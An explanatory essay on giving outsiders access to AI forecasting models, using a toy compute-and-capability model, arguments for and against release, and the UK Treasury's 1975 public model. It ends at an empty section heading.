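# Public access to AI forecasting models for outside scenario analysis

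## What an AI forecasting model is and what public access to it can mean

An AI forecasting model is a set of equations, usually written as a computer program, that turns stated numbers into projections of how much computing power AI developers will use, how capable their systems will become, or how those systems will affect the economy. Public access means that people outside the organisation that built the model can inspect it or, with fuller access, run it on their own assumptions. Access comes in degrees. A government, for example, can publish anything from a single projected figure in a report to the whole program and the data behind it.

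Small research groups hold some of the best-known models. The AI Futures Project, funded by donations and grants, runs one on a public website, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and computing power, runs another. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published a smaller one in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Developers also make projections. OpenAI has projected its own spending on computing power up to 2030, but Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, had to take the figures from a press report. Governments, including the UK's, project computing power for planning, and consultancies build models for paying clients. Outsiders ask for the models themselves partly because of their influence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting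 and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, argue that these models increasingly shape expectations and investment, yet they found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested two of the influential ones. They also point out that decision-makers can learn little from a bare probability about whether their own actions would change it. For example, an official weighing a limit on chip exports wants to know how the projection changes if computing power grows half as fast, and a printed forecast seldom covers that case.

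### A model in three lines

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises as training methods improve, so matching last year's result takes less hardware. Because better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, forecasters multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

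The last step converts effective compute into a measure of capability. A common choice is the time horizon. A system with a time horizon of 24 hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 24 hours.

A toy version of a capability model then needs three lines, where *t* is the number of years from now and the caret means "to the power of":

```
compute                = 4^t
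algorithmic efficiency = 3^t
time horizon (hours)   = 24 × (compute × algorithmic efficiency)^r
```

Compute and efficiency both start at 1 today. The exponent *r* sets how strongly capability responds to effective compute. When *r* is 1, doubling effective compute doubles the time horizon.

The toy model's numbers are rough, but they are close to published estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, estimates that compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, as compute per dollar improved about 1.5 times a year and spending grew about 2.5 times. It uses a threefold yearly gain for algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which the study rounds down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. The toy model multiplies 4 by 3 to get a twelvefold rise. Its starting value of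 24 hours is just under the 27 hours that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported for the best public models.

The model projects a time horizon of 288 hours after one year and 3,456 hours after two, which is more than a year and a half of one person's full-time work.

An input is a number that a user feeds into the model. The toy has four: the 4, the 3, the 24 and the *r*. Sensitivity analysis means changing inputs, one at a time or together, to see how far the result moves. Here it moves a long way:

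| Change to the toy | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12× | 3,456 hours |
| Efficiency grows 2× a year | 8× | 1,536 hours |
| Efficiency grows 6× a year | 24× | 13,824 hours |
| *r* is 0.5 | 12× | 288 hours |
| Compute grows 2× a year, efficiency unaffected | 6× | 864 hours |
| Compute grows 2× a year and efficiency slows with it | 3.5× | 288 hours |

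Past data suggest that efficiency grows about threefold a year, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers cannot rule out anything between twofold and sixfold. After two years, that uncertainty alone makes a ninefold difference between the lowest and highest estimates.

The exponent *r* probably deserves more suspicion than either growth factor. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that implies an *r* of about 0.9. METR's earlier trend, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, which implies an *r* of about 0.5. The modeller's choice between these trends changes the two-year result from a few hundred hours to thousands.

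A structural assumption is a choice built into a model's equations, which a user cannot alter by changing an input. One of several in the toy model is that its third line is a power law, so the time horizon grows without limit. Whitfill and colleagues use the same shape and tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in compute. On logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, as a power law requires, but the line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not regard the test as decisive. The last step of METR's small model instead gives the share of AI research work that AI can automate, which follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

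The toy model also assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year whatever happens to compute. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that algorithmic progress slows when compute does, because people find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. In their structure, halving the growth rate of compute (from fourfold a year to twofold, since two years of doubling make one fourfold year) also halves the growth rate of efficiency. After the slowdown, the toy model gives 864 hours and their structure gives 288. A user could not discover this difference by changing the compute input.

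A judgement is an adjustment that the forecaster makes outside the equations. Suppose the toy model gives 3,456 hours, but its author worries that good training data will run short and publishes 2,000 instead. The difference of 1,456 hours is judgement, and rerunning the model will not reproduce it. These adjustments can be large. Eli Lifland, who helped make the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), got a median date of late 2030 for the full automation of coding from the model. He moved it to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it leaves out. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo listed private information, which he did not describe, among the considerations behind his own estimate.

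A forecast and a scenario can contain the same number but make different claims. A forecast states what its author expects, for example, that AI systems will have a time horizon of 3,456 hours in two years. A scenario states what the model projects under certain assumptions, for example, that the time horizon will be 3,456 hours if compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold, and *r* is 1. A measured value of 500 hours would prove the forecast wrong, but it would count against the scenario only if compute and efficiency had grown at those rates. Epoch AI describes the outputs of GATE, its model of AI and the economy, as "conditional forecasts" and explicitly says they are not its own expectations, so they are scenarios in the sense used here.

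Forecasts often come with probabilities. To calculate them, the modeller gives each input a range instead of a single value, draws from the ranges many times, runs the model on each draw and counts the outcomes. Drawing the toy model's efficiency growth from between 2 and 6 would yield a spread of time horizons with a median and tails. This spread reflects the ranges the modeller chose, though it can look like a measurement. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's small model, calls its assumptions "basically educated guesses".

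### Compute, capability and economic effects

A compute forecast needs only the first line of the toy model. Genewein and colleagues note that it is the easiest kind of forecast to make, because compute has grown steadily for a decade or longer and its causes, hardware prices and spending, are measurable. Real versions split the line into several parts. Epoch AI's projection of the training compute of future AI models uses six inputs, including investment in the largest training run, the number of models published each year and the price-performance of hardware. The forecast gives an amount of computation and does not show what the resulting systems can do.

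Capability forecasts depend on all three lines of the toy model, so they inherit the uncertainty about efficiency and about *r*. They also depend on how capability is measured. The time horizon is one measure among several, and Kinniment and colleagues write in the full title of their update that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Many capability models also include a feedback loop that the toy model lacks, in which more capable AI speeds up AI research and so raises efficiency faster. The presence and strength of this loop can matter more than the growth rate of compute.

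Forecasts of economic effects need at least one more step, from capability to output, jobs or wages. A system's time horizon, even one of 3,456 hours, does not determine whether firms will reorganise around it or whether regulators will let them. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three stages that may come at quite different times. In a 2023 survey they cite, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour, which also requires adoption, only by 2116. GATE tries to model the whole process. Investment pays for compute, which yields more capable AI. The AI automates tasks, which raises output, and the extra output pays for more investment. The toy model lets the user decide how fast compute grows, but in GATE compute depends partly on the economy that AI is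 changing, so users cannot straightforwardly impose a compute path. Epoch AI recommends GATE for qualitative dynamics and warns that its quantitative predictions are much less reliable.

### Levels of access

Suppose the toy model's owner publishes only its results, and the result is a time horizon of 288 hours in two years. An outsider can compare this with rival projections now and with the measured figure later, but can do very little else. Two different sets of assumptions lead to 288 hours. In one, capability responds weakly to effective compute, and a chip shortage would lower the figure further. In the other, compute growth slows and efficiency growth slows with it, so the figure already includes the shortage. An official considering export limits needs to know which set the model uses. A reader also can't tell whether the equations produced 288 or the author adjusted it down from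 a larger number. For a three-line model, a report that prints every equation and input amounts to releasing the model, since anyone can retype it. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, by METR's count, so retyping it would take much more work.

Publishing results for several official scenarios can show readers how much an input matters. If the owner runs the toy model with efficiency growing twofold, threefold and sixfold, readers learn that this one input moves the answer ninefold, and they can estimate the cases in between. But a reader who wants to see compute growth at half the present rate can do so only if the publisher ran that scenario. Official scenarios also tend to change several inputs at once. Epoch AI's compute projections come in median, aggressive and conservative versions, which differ in investment, in the number of models near the size of the largest and in the total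 number of models. Changing these inputs together makes each version a more coherent picture of a possible future, but it also prevents readers from attributing the difference between two versions to any single input.

An interactive tool is a web page on which users change some inputs without seeing or editing the code. The export official can set compute growth to 2 and read off 864 hours. That is what the toy model projects, but it may be a poor forecast of what would happen, because the tool has no slider for the structure in which efficiency growth slows too and the result is 288 hours. Unit conversions can also contain hidden defaults. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web page that turns any path of compute into a path of time horizons, and users may enter the path in dollars or in computing operations. If they enter dollars, the page applies a fixed rate of improvement in hardware prices,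 taken from 2018 to 2025. Entering operations avoids this assumption.

A developer can turn a structural assumption into an input by adding a switch for the equation. The AI Futures Project did this for the shape of its time-horizon trend, which users can make exponential, faster than exponential or slower. Switches don't let users look for errors, however. Epoch AI warns that GATE becomes unreliable at some settings because the program fails to find the right solution, and it advises users to change the settings slightly and see whether a strange result persists. That is sensible, but a user with only the web page still has to guess whether an odd curve is an economic finding or a numerical fault.

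A code release, meaning publication of the program itself, lets an outsider rewrite the toy model's second line so that efficiency follows compute, which changes the result from 864 to 288. Outsiders can also check the program for mistakes, change inputs that had no slider, and test whether a conclusion holds in a simpler model. Kwa tested this by building his own model with 8 parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33, and found the larger model's conclusions fairly robust to simplification. But the code does not necessarily include the reasons for its inputs, such as why efficiency growth is set to 3.

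Code with data closes much of that gap. Outsiders can reproduce the published result, provided it didn't depend on the author's judgement, and can then refit the inputs. They can drop data points they distrust, and they can estimate *r* either from all the years since 2019 or only from the most recent ones, a choice that moves it from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Their results are still limited by the quality of the data. To reconstruct OpenAI's past compute, Whitfill and colleagues worked from the organisation's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and they had to guess which chips it used and how fully. The data on efficiency are worse, because leading developers keep their best techniques to themselves. Outsiders can estimate those developers' gains only indirectly, as Genewein and colleagues observe.

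A proprietary input is one that only a company knows, or that a licence forbids its buyers to publish. The remaining level of access, supervised access to confidential data, lets people chosen by the owner see such inputs under agreed conditions. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks with internal data on its AI research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers concluded the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. In the toy model, the cause would be a change in the 3 or in *r*, not the 4. No outsider working from public data could have established that. But Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that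 the company removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Supervised access need not include the code of any forecasting model, and it mainly answers questions for the people given access. Everyone else receives a report of the results, and METR's report does not give readers the number they would need to update the toy model.

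## Deciding whether to release a model: the arguments for and against

Economists debated whether to release their models before AI forecasters did. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills before the US Congress would cost, and some legislators have pressed it for years to show how it does so. In 2019, Senator Mike Lee complained in *Make CBO Show Their Work* that an economic stimulus had created 2.6 million jobs instead of 8 million, and that nobody could find out what went wrong because CBO's models were a "black box". CBO now publishes some models and withholds others, and its reasons for both also apply to AI forecasting models. AI forecasters also have two problems that budget forecasters mostly avoid. They are predicting something that has never happened, and private companies hold much of the data they need.

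### Arguments for release

Releasing a model lets outsiders find mistakes that its developers missed. This is true of any model, but it matters more for AI forecasting because events may not expose the mistakes in time. A weather forecaster learns tomorrow whether today's forecast was wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, would arrive only once, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it. Skill at short, well-defined questions may not carry over to predicting AGI either. The remaining way to find mistakes is to inspect the equations, code and inputs, which outsiders can't do if the owner keeps them private.

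Bets on a forecast are a poor substitute for access to the model behind it. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people, and invited sceptics to bet against it. The project reported that one of them, Diego Basch, bet $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028. If Basch wins, the project will learn that something in its forecast was wrong, but not which input or equation.

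Sarma and colleagues found two models untested: Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020), which estimates the compute that transformative AI would need by comparison with the human brain, and Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023), which projects how quickly AI would speed up its own development. Cotra's model drew thoughtful written critiques, though. Sarma and colleagues say their reading of the literature was not systematic, and language models drafted most of their text, so they may have missed some checks. Their finding also fits newer models less well. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal identified problems that one of the forecasters agreed to fix, and Kwa's small model was partly a test of the AI Futures Project's larger one.

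Releasing a model doesn't ensure that anyone checks it, though. Cotra's model had been public for more than five years when Sarma and colleagues made their complaint. Checking also needs willing researchers and funding. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend making validation an ongoing job, with the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models receive. Funders would pay for independent replications, competing models with different structural assumptions, and "red teams" that look for circumstances in which a forecast fails. Researchers would keep a common record of the values that each leading model uses and compare predictions with outcomes. Sarma and colleagues want this work spread across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, and want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They concede that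 most of this would come too late if AGI arrives within a few years, but think that building this system needlessly would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting it.

Publishing a model also helps people see what they disagree about. Two people who reject each other's dates may differ over only one number in a model, but neither can tell until both see the assumptions. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommended in 2023 that everyone involved in AI policy flag assumptions as assumptions and consider what follows if they are wrong. A dispute over AI 2027 shows why this helps. The project had published an estimate that humans without AI help would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, and that AIs doing the research would need about one. Steve Newman objected that such a speed-up requires every part of the work to accelerate, because the slowest part limits the whole.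 (If 5% of the work stayed at human speed, the hundred years could not shrink below five.) Ryan Greenblatt replied, in an exchange that the AI Futures Project reprinted, that AIs better at research than the best humans would leave no tasks at human speed, and that the serious constraint is compute for experiments. Somebody could try to measure how much more an AI could learn from a fixed amount of compute, which is a far narrower question than whether superintelligence is near.

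However, seeing an assumption doesn't settle whether it is right. Cotra's model depends on estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, which span orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues report critics' argument that people who start with different beliefs about such numbers may barely change their minds when they see the model's calculations.

A third reason for release is that people affected by a policy could test the forecast behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Their example is a limit on open releases of AI models, which would disadvantage the people and companies who stand to benefit from them. If such a company could run the government's forecasting model with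 its own assumptions, it could see whether the case for the limit still held. CBO (2026) lists a similar aim among its three goals for transparency. It wants people to be able to gauge how an estimate would change if policies or circumstances differed, and it publishes simple tools for this.

But Narayanan and Kapoor ask only for a clear account of process and evidence, not a model that anyone can run, and a good written account might serve most people better than code that few can use. A released model also lets people test only the premises it includes. For example, a slider for compute growth doesn't help someone who thinks time horizons measure the wrong thing.

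Finally, outsiders can use what an owner publishes to build competing scenarios and forecasts. One reader of AI 2027 wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the decisive speed-up until the next decade. FutureSearch, in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, forecast later dates, citing research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and probable government intervention. However, people who start from a published model tend to keep its basic structure. Sarma and colleagues worry that the field already relies on a few frameworks built around compute, whose agreement may reflect shared blind spots. A release that inspired ten variants of one program would make that worse. Owners can do little about this, but funders can support models built from a different starting point.

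### Arguments against release

Some users will take a scenario for a forecast. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to its website within weeks of publishing AI 2027, and had to explain that its median date for the events was later than the date in the story. The dates differ because of the way people write scenarios. In the project's illustration, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of slowing AI down. A writer who always picks the likelier branch leaves all three out, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The most likely story therefore runs faster than the typical outcome. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has kept insisting that AI 2027 is not a prophecy.

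Withholding the model would not have prevented this confusion, since visitors could misread the story without using the code. An interactive tool may even reduce the confusion, because someone who changes an input and sees the date move by years learns that the date depends on the inputs. If that person then posts a screenshot of the date without the inputs, people who see it don't learn this.

Partisans can also choose inputs to get the answer they want. An opponent of regulation could set the toy model's efficiency growth to 2 and *r* to 0.5 and report a time horizon of 192 hours in two years. An advocate could choose 6 and 1 and report 13,824 hours. The second answer is 72 times the first, yet published data give at least some support to all four values. This is a serious objection to release, but publishers can choose inputs the same way, and while a model stays private they are the only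 ones who can. Once it is public, anyone can rerun the advocate's version and show which input the result depends on most.

Newspapers might also report the advocate's 13,824 hours as the publisher's own projection. The UK Treasury has had to consider this risk since a 1975 law required it to give outsiders access to its economic model. A publisher can reduce the risk by keeping a dated official run on its site for journalists to check against, and by forbidding users to present their results as official.

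The objection with the highest stakes is that forecasts change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and that pessimistic ones may slow it. They cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The US chip industry used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, companies feared falling behind it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The fear is that companies or states will treat a forecast of rapid AI progress as the schedule of a race. Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, considers the suspicion that AI predictions fulfil themselves well justified. The AI 2027 team denied aiming for a self-fulfilling prophecy in a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, and wrote that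 they hoped their story would not come true. Whatever the forecasters intend, a warning about a race can still lead each side to believe that the other is racing. Some critics fear the opposite effect, that dramatic timelines make people fatalistic.

Moore's Law is good evidence that a forecast can coordinate an industry, but it was a trend line that anyone could read without a model. Most of this effect comes from a forecast's headline date, so keeping the program private would prevent little of it. Releasing the program would also let outsiders estimate what they would gain by racing. A ministry that ran the toy model would find that raising yearly compute growth from fourfold to eightfold makes the time horizon after two years four times longer if *r* is 1, but only twice as long if *r* is 0.5. This could encourage or discourage the ministry, but it would at least learn that the benefit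 depends on *r*, which nobody knows well.

Releasing a model can expose confidential inputs even when the owner removes them from the published files. Members of Congress asked CBO whether the law stops it from publishing models, and CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) explains that in some cases users could combine a model with CBO's published projections to work out confidential inputs, such as tax data. In the toy model, suppose that a developer tells a government in confidence how fast its algorithmic efficiency is growing. The government publishes the equations, the fourfold annual growth in compute, an *r* of 1 and the result of 3,456 hours after two years, but not the developer's figure. Any reader can divide 3,456 by the starting value of 24 to get 144, then divide by 16 for two years of compute growth to get 9. Efficiency therefore grew ninefold in two years, or threefold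 a year, which is the confidential figure.

Rounding the published result would barely protect the developer's figure. If the government had published only "between 3,000 and 4,000 hours", the same calculation would put yearly efficiency growth between 2.8 and 3.2. Hiding *r* as well would help only until the government published a second scenario. If compute grew twofold a year, the result would be 864 hours, a quarter of 3,456. Halving compute growth divides the two-year result by 2 to the power of 2*r*, so *r* must be 1, and the developer's figure follows as before. If an interactive tool hid both numbers, anyone who knew or guessed the equations could work them out from two runs.

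A developer might reveal its spending plans this way, or a security agency its estimate of a rival state's compute. The usual remedy is to publish the model with a public estimate in place of the secret number, such as 3 for efficiency growth when the developer's true figure is 4. Outsiders can then run the model and examine its structure, but they can't reproduce the official result. If the owner publishes that result too, outsiders can again work out the secret number.

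Releasing a model may also make officials less candid. Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations, partly so that staff can write frankly. CBO keeps its work on unpublished proposals confidential so that members of Congress can develop a bill before defending it. Neither practice obviously covers a model, because frank discussion happens in memos and drafts, and an owner can publish equations without them. The concern is stronger for the adjustments officials make using their own judgement. Anyone who has the model can see how far an official's published figure departs from what the equations give, and ask why. A cautious official might then stop making adjustments that improve the forecast, or hide them in an input. Publishing each adjustment with a sentence of explanation seems the better answer.

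Supporting a public model takes staff time and money. CBO reports that almost all its staff spend some time on transparency, and that it has to balance this against answering Congress promptly. Before code is posted, a division director contacts CBO's research director for a review, which checks whether others could replicate the results and whether the files contain sensitive information, according to a 2023 CBO presentation. *A Good Start*, a paper by critics of CBO, counted only six models on the agency's GitHub page over five years. It reports that when asked about this, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, pointed to the work of estimating the cost of 2025's main budget bill. Some of the expense of releasing a model is worthwhile even without outside users, because new employees can also rerun code that was prepared for the public. An owner can cut the rest by posting the code without offering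 help.

### Where each objection applies

Most of these objections concern a model's inputs or results, or how people use them, and only the cost of support is mainly about the program itself.

| Objection | What it concerns | What a limited release can do |
|---|---|---|
| Users take scenarios for forecasts | Results | A tool can print the inputs beside every result |
| Partisans choose convenient inputs | Outsiders' runs | Publishing only official scenarios prevents it, but also prevents honest tests |
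| The public credits outsiders' results to the publisher | Outsiders' runs | A tool can label every run as the user's own |
| Forecasts change what they predict | The headline result | Very little, unless the owner withholds the result too |
| Secrets leak | Inputs, and sometimes equations | Public substitutes work if the official result stays private |
| Officials become less candid | Judgements and drafts | The owner can publish the model and keep drafts private |
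| Support costs money | The program | The owner can post code without support |

The entry about equations matters mostly for AI developers. A budget office's equations are rarely worth stealing, but a developer's rivals would like to have its private estimate of how capability responds to compute, whether that estimate is an input or part of the code.

### Speculative risk estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction should not guide policy, however openly they are published. They reason that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past events or a reliable theory, and that neither exists for extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by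 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. An expert at the 75th percentile gave 12%, at least a hundred times the figure given by a superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

Track records also cannot show whose estimates of very unlikely events to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the difference with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. They conclude that governments should not adopt costly restrictions based on such estimates. A reader commented beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and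 Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary.

Open models solve only part of this problem. Most participants in the tournament used no quantitative model of the worst outcomes, so they have only written reasoning to release. The best-known public models mostly project other things, such as computing power, the automation of coding or economic output. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones like these in principle, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but warn that the milestones are often ambiguous. For example, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance to a question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, because the question's small print defines intelligence by performance on graduate exams. A public model has the same weakness if its output is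 a poor measure of what policymakers care about, and releasing the code doesn't fix that.

Where a model does exist, publishing it supplies the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, but it doesn't make guesses reliable. It could even make them look more authoritative than they are. A program with dozens of parameters and a chart of probabilities resembles the calculations behind asteroid risk, which rest on thousands of observed impacts, but much of it may rest on what Kwa called educated guesses. Whether publication helps probably depends on the reader. An analyst who runs the toy model on defensible inputs and gets answers that differ by a factor of 72 will trust a single figure less, while someone who hears only that the figure came from an open-source model may trust it more. Publishing the spread of results alongside the code, as prominently as the median, would also help people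 who never run the model.

Each side has at times used its own published work as an argument. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project answers Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view of AI by pointing to its forecasts, and calls its "entire corpus" its strongest response. Readers can examine that response, but they may need it less over the next few years than either side supposes. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written by members of both camps, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found considerable agreement on near-term capabilities and policy priorities.

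### Governments and developers

Taxpayers fund a government's model, and it informs decisions that bind people who cannot opt out. Lee complained that Congress treats CBO's estimates as though they had come down from Mount Sinai "on stone tablets". Congress Docket's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025) records that in January 2025 a House member introduced a bill to make CBO publish its models and data routines, and that the bill went to the Budget Committee, with no action since.

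An order President Trump signed in May 2025 already tells agencies to publish the models, including source code, behind scientific information that they expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The Justice Department's *New Executive Order on "Gold Standard Science"* explains that staff may use FOIA exemption 5 to withhold such a model only if the head of the agency authorises it in writing, after notice to the White House science office. The order therefore gives little weight to the argument that release would make staff less candid. It does make exceptions for national security, confidential business information and models that agencies use to pick enforcement targets. An agency that based export controls on its own projection of AI capability would probably have to publish the model, while any figures a developer had supplied in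 confidence would stay private. That seems roughly right, because the public has a claim on the model it paid for but did not pay for the developer's data.

A company that pays for a forecasting model itself and builds it for its own planning has much less obligation to share it with outsiders. The case for release gets stronger when the company uses its forecasts to influence others. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a March 2025 submission in which Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic sells AI, and such a forecast can affect regulation, investment and demand for its products. That doesn't make the date wrong, but officials had good reason to ask whether it came from a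 model and, if so, to want to run that model.

Sarma and colleagues give examples from AI testing of why such interests matter. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford complains that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". The article calls for companies to publish forecasts and more detailed projections of the risks from their systems. Releasing the code for a developer's forecasting model would let outsiders check its arithmetic, but not whether the company had chosen its private inputs to suit itself.

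Those inputs are also the main reason to ask developers for anything. Developers can count the experiments that AI agents run, the share of code that AI writes and how often that code fails, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that developers are best placed to model how far AI is automating AI research. They suggest that companies build such models now, in standard formats, and keep them private until regulators or trusted evaluators have a secure way to receive the results. No company has much reason to go first, because rivals, regulators and the press could use its figures against it, so Sarma and colleagues look to industry commitments or government-brokered agreements. A reader of the Transformer article warned that sensitive information could also reach competing laboratories or hostile states, and asked for workable mechanisms instead of more calls for transparency. The measurements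 would be more useful to outside forecasters than the program, because forecasters could build their own model but would have to guess the numbers to put in it.

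## Setting the terms of access: the UK Treasury model since 1975

From 1975 to 2011, the law required the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, to let members of the public run its forecasting model. The model, which the Treasury first developed in 1970, was a large set of equations for the national economy and did not use AI. Anyone who released an AI forecasting model would also have to decide what to hand over, what to charge, who supplies the inputs, and whose forecast the result is.

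### How the duty became law

Jeremy Bray, a Labour MP with great faith in computer models, was pressing the Treasury about its forecasting before the law existed. In February 1975 he asked for the model's manual to be put in the House of Commons Library. A minister replied that it had been there since December, according to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament. MPs could already read about the model but couldn't run it.

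Later that year Bray tried to add a duty to publish forecasts to the government's Industry Bill, which mainly concerned ministers' dealings with companies. Bruce-Gardyne (1985) recalled in *Mr Lawson tries to put the genie back in the bottle* that the Labour government opposed the idea. Nigel Lawson, a Conservative who was close to contemptuous of forecasting, saw a chance to embarrass ministers and persuaded his party's leaders to back Bray. On 2 July the government moved to delete a schedule headed "Disclosure of Information by Government" and lost by 230 votes to 147, with Bray and Lawson both voting against the deletion, according to Hansard. The ministers who had to open the model had voted against doing so. The vote was almost certainly the defeat that Bruce-Gardyne described.

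### What Schedule 5 required

Schedule 5 of the *Industry Act 1975* required the Treasury to keep a model that could show how the economy would probably respond to different assumptions about government policy, events abroad and anything else the Treasury thought important. The model had to produce quarterly forecasts of at least gross domestic product, unemployment, the current account, retail prices and average earnings. It also had to be on a computer. Without that requirement, the Treasury might have argued that the manual in the library was enough. Members of the public could use the computer in office hours "to make forecasts based on their own assumptions", for a reasonable fee.

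The Treasury also had to publish its own forecasts at least twice a year, with a margin of error where possible. From time to time, it had to publish an analysis of the errors that would have remained even if the assumptions behind those forecasts had been right.

The duty to analyse errors involves separating two causes of a bad forecast, wrong inputs and a bad model. The result alone doesn't show which was responsible, so the forecaster waits until the true inputs are known and reruns the old model with them. Any error that remains comes from the model.

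Suppose a forecaster used the toy model described earlier to project a time horizon of 3,456 hours in two years, and the measured figure turned out to be 500. Suppose compute had also grown threefold a year instead of fourfold, and efficiency twofold instead of threefold. With the true growth rates, the model gives 24 × 9 × 4, or 864 hours. The original forecast was about seven times too high. Wrong inputs account for a factor of 4 (3,456 divided by 864), and error in the model itself accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7 (864 divided by 500). Better data on chips and algorithms would have removed only the first error.

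The same test exposes forecasts that are right by luck. If the measured time horizon were exactly 3,456 hours, the forecast would look perfect. But if compute had grown eightfold a year, rerunning the model with that growth rate would give 13,824 hours. The forecaster would learn that the model's estimate was four times too high and that a wrong input had hidden the error.

However, the split between input error and model error depends on what the forecaster counts as an assumption. Schedule 5 referred to the assumptions "set out in the forecasts". A wrong exponent *r* in the toy model is an input error if the author lists *r* among them, but counts against the model if the author leaves it in the code without comment. An undisclosed judgement also counts against the model, because it stays in the forecast when the listed inputs are corrected. The rule therefore usefully gives a publisher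 who wants the model to look good a reason to list as many assumptions as possible.

### How access worked

The Treasury opened the model about fifteen months after the vote. In October 1975 a Treasury minister, Edmund Dell, told Bray that the Treasury could not settle the form of the public model because no adequate forecasting model of the monetary sector existed yet (Hansard). Another MP, Marcus Lipton, asked what use "this weapon" was and whether members might have a look at it (Hansard, *Macro-economic model*). When Bray asked again in April 1976, Dell said the Treasury was negotiating with several computer bureaux, which sold time on their machines (Hansard).

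The Treasury announced the licences on 20 October 1976. Non-commercial users paid a reduced royalty, and MPs got no special facilities beyond that discount, Hansard reports. By January 1978, five commercial bureaux and the university computer centres of London, Edinburgh and Manchester offered the model. Each bureau and centre had the programs, documentation and historical data, but users had to provide the "forward data" themselves (Hansard, 1978). The Treasury also sold a technical manual for £1.50.

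Forward data are the future values of everything the model takes as given. Receiving the model without them is like receiving the toy model's three equations and the history of compute, but not the 4 or the 3. An outsider could make a forecast with these materials, but could not reproduce the Treasury's without knowing its assumptions. The arrangement met the wording of Schedule 5, which promised that the public could make forecasts on "their own assumptions", but a newcomer had to estimate a long list of future values before getting any result.

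### Who used it and to what effect

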